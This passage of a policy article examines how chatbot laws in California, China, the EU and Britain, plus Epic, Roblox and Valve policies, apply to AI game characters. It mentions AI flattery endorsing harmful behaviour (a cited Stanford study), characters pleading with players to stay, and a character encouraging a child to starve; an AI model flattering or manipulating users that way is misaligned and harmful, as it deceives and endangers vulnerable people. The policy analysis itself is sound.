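That test is hard for a character that runs on a general-purpose language model to pass. The gatekeeper passes if he turns every question about football back to the tournament. If a patient player can get him to discuss last night's match for ten minutes, he probably fails, even if his prompt gives him a medieval persona. The exemption depends on what the character can do, so a studio can lose it if its guardrails are weak.

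If the gatekeeper loses the exemption, it is a companion chatbot only if it also meets the definition. A character that forgets players after each round may not be able to sustain a relationship, although a court could decide that several conversations in one round are enough. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that once a chatbot is outside the exemptions, its purpose doesn't determine whether it meets the definition, and the firm expects more chatbots to meet it as they improve. Memory may matter more in New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's law, unlike California's, refers to whether a chatbot can retain a user's history.

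Epic's characters are supposed to direct a player who mentions self-harm to professional help. Under a strict reading of the exemption, a character that does this is discussing self-harm and no longer qualifies. A studio could avoid this by having ordinary code display the referral as a separate message.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

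Lawmakers added the exemption late. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments exempted video games and smart speakers and replaced outside audits with reports from the companies themselves, and the bill lost some support as a result. ArcaMax reported that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was among those that withdrew their support, objecting to "industry-friendly exemptions". The group's objection is understandable, since a child can become attached to a character in a game as easily as to one in an app. But the final wording exempts far fewer game characters than the phrase "exempted video games" suggests.

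### Adam's Law, from July 2027

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a stricter law to protect children. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text posted on the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026) uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it keeps the exemption for video games.

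Operators that admit children will have to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. By default, the chatbot must not remember earlier conversations, and a child may use it for only an hour at a time and two hours a day. A parent with a linked account can change these settings. This is more flexible than Roblox's rule, since a parent who approved of the Friday campaign could turn on memory.

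The time limits could affect adults too. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone the children's protections, and can't relax a user's default settings until it actually knows that the user is an adult. A group of adults could therefore lose their AI game master after an hour, in the middle of a fight.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to a child that it is human, conscious or "capable of emotion". This rule is sensible for an app that presents itself as a friend, but in a story it would forbid most of what characters do. A knight who says he misses his brother is claiming an emotion, and a guard who swears he is an honest man is claiming to be human. The law makes no exception for role-play, so a studio with young players has a strong reason to keep its characters within the video-game exemption, even if they can then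 talk about very little.

If the operator decides that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to reach a crisis helpline, or both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents, but the law allows them to offer the helpline instead. The law doesn't specify whether a person or a program makes the decision about the danger. The helpline would at least connect the child to a person, but that person would know nothing about the game.

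Once operators have sent a parent such a warning, or know that the child has come to serious harm, they must keep for at least three years any record of a conversation that shows serious self-harm or a risk of it. A company that never stored the conversation may have nothing to keep. Epic's policy of not saving transcripts would protect the child's privacy but leave the family with no evidence.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's separate duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so there seems to be a six-month gap before the replacement duties begin.

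### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide "ongoing emotional interaction", according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer service and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction, but games have no specific exemption. The rules cover a virtual boyfriend in a dating game, and probably a squire who travels with the player for months and asks about their day. They probably don't cover a shopkeeper who haggles over swords. Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based outside China.

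Minors are not allowed to have virtual partners or relatives. The ban on relatives could be an obstacle for role-playing games, which often begin by giving the player a family. An AI little sister who chats with a 12-year-old every evening would probably violate it, but one with scripted lines would not.

Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other emotional services. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, limit spending and block particular characters. Blocking particular characters is a good idea that Epic could copy, because a parent could then block a disturbing character and still allow the others.

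The service must give every user a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. It must also stop promptly when someone asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. It could therefore be unlawful for a character to beg a player to stay for one more quest, at least if the player is trying to end the conversation and not just leave a location in the game.

These are the only rules covered here that explicitly require staff. Providers must have enough people and technology to manage content, in proportion to the service's size and users. If a user is in extreme distress, the service must produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help. If their life is in danger, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

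The earlier draft that the regulator released in December 2025 required a human operator to take over in such an emergency, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes. The final text, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates in full into Japanese, requires the provider to give help but does not specify that a person must do so. The dropped requirement was the closest any of these governments came to requiring real-time human oversight of a character. A large service would have needed trained staff at all hours, but few conversations involve such an emergency, so the cost would probably have been bearable.

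The highest fine under the rules is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for a violation that harms someone's life or health. That would have little effect on a large studio, but the authorities can also order a service to shut down, which would be a more serious penalty.

### Europe, Britain and the age-rating bodies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. It may be obvious with a non-human character such as a talking banana in Fortnite, but it is not obvious with a game master in a text game, because a human could type the same sentences and a multiplayer game may have both human and AI game masters.

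The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but an ordinary game character doesn't count as high-risk.

Rules that require an AI label don't account for a human host who takes over a character. Roblox's sample notice reads "This is an AI-powered conversation, not human", which becomes false as soon as the host starts typing. A player might tell a program things they wouldn't tell a stranger, so the game should change the label whenever a person takes over.

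Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 deals mainly with what users post and share. It requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly, and to protect children from material such as encouragement to suicide. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, said that a chatbot's output counts as user-generated content if one user made the chatbot and shared it with others. A character built by an outside developer on Roblox or Fortnite probably fits that description. Epic's Darth Vader probably didn't, because Epic both made the character and ran the service, although both kinds of character can say the same things to the same child. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

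The main age-rating bodies for Western games, the ESRB in North America and PEGI in Europe, rely mostly on what developers tell them. The ESRB rates Fortnite as a whole Teen for "Diverse Content", and PEGI gives it an exclamation mark instead of an age. Both ratings reflect the fact that nobody can predict everything a player will encounter there. Steam's survey and Epic's questionnaire both use developers' answers to produce ratings for several regions. A developer can truthfully report that an AI character doesn't swear, but the rating will be wrong if the character later does.

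The rules differ most in whom they bind and what they would change about a character:

| Rules | Who must comply | Main demand on a game character | Must a person watch or step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games | Developer | No medical guidance or romance with players | No |
| Roblox | Developer | Open-ended conversation and lasting memory for adults only | No |
| Valve | Developer | Guardrails against illegal content | Valve's staff review games before release and assess reports |
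| California, SB 243 | Operator | Crisis referrals, unless the character is exempt | No |
| California, Adam's Law | Operator | Time limits and no claims of emotion to children, unless exempt | A parent or helpline in an emergency |
| China | Provider | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | Content staff, and intervention in an emergency |
| EU AI Act | Provider | A clear sign that it is an AI, unless obvious | No |

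### The case for strict limits, and the objections

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a draft of Adam's Law, bases much of its case on evidence about AI flattery. It cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people's answers did. A single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, yet users trusted such systems more and wanted to keep using them. A company that measures success by how long people talk to its AI therefore has little reason to remove the flattery.

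The study was about advice, which differs in some ways from a game. The argument applies fairly well to a companion who follows a teenager through months of play, but a goblin who calls every plan a player makes brilliant may just be a good joke. Epic already gives developers figures on how often players talk to their characters.

More importantly for oversight, nobody has to read a child's conversations to enforce strict limits such as a two-hour cap or the deletion of a character's memory. These limits also curb the slow attachment that line-by-line filters miss. They preserve privacy and save staff time but reduce freedom of play for every player, including the great majority who were never at risk.

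Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of harm such as encouraging self-harm. His veto message, quoted in a later California Legislature analysis, objected to "such broad restrictions" on conversational AI. He was right at least about the wording, because any general-purpose language model can say something harmful and no honest developer could have promised otherwise. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, saw the veto as largely a victory for technology companies that had lobbied hard against the bill.

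Businesses also object to the cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the draft of Adam's Law too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said its costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The second complaint is more convincing. Under the final law, each operator needs an outside audit by 2029 or before its first public release, whichever is later, and another every two years, according to CalMatters (2026). Epic could easily pay for these audits, but a two-person studio could not. The studio can cover similar characters with one audit, which helps a little, and the video-game exemption would help much more if its limits were clearer. OpenAI, however, supported the law.

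Developers disagree about labels as well. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, has argued that stores should stop labelling games that use AI, because nearly all games will use it. His argument is reasonable for programmers' tools, which Valve's new form no longer covers, but much weaker for live AI characters. A label lets players know that a character is improvising and that nobody has checked what it says about subjects such as medicine.

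Players lose the most in long or dark stories. Adults can't use Roblox's own model for horror, and teenagers there can't have an AI game master that remembers them. Most of this loss comes from rules that treat remembering the plot like remembering the player's private life. If Roblox allowed memory of the plot and kept its ban on memory of private life, the four 15-year-olds could have their campaign, and "Your AI friend" would still be for adults only.

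### Staff, deadlines and incidents

China requires enough staff but doesn't give a number, and the other rules set no minimum for developers or operators. A studio could meet Valve's requirement with a well-described filter and nobody on duty. A fixed ratio of staff to players would be a mistake, because a game whose characters only discuss swords needs fewer reviewers than one with a virtual boyfriend. But the rules could at least require a studio to name someone who can switch a character off and to state that person's hours.

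Deadlines are just as vague. China tells providers to set their own time limit for answering complaints, so a provider could choose a month. The June draft of Adam's Law gave operators 12 hours to warn a parent about a child at substantial risk. The final law changes the deadline to "as soon as practicable" and lets the operator choose the helpline instead of warning a parent. A 12-hour limit would have been too slow for a child in immediate danger, but parents could have checked whether a company had met it.

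From July 2027, operators covered by California's SB 243 must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the figures. The public will learn only a little about incidents from them. A high number could mean that a chatbot attracts many people in distress, or that its software is good at noticing them. The figures don't measure how often the chatbot gave a harmful answer.

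Under Adam's Law, operators must post a summary of each audit and give outsiders a way to report incidents involving children. The June draft would also have let people read other people's reports, but the final version does not. A parent who reports that a character encouraged her son to starve himself therefore has no right to find out whether other parents have reported the same thing.
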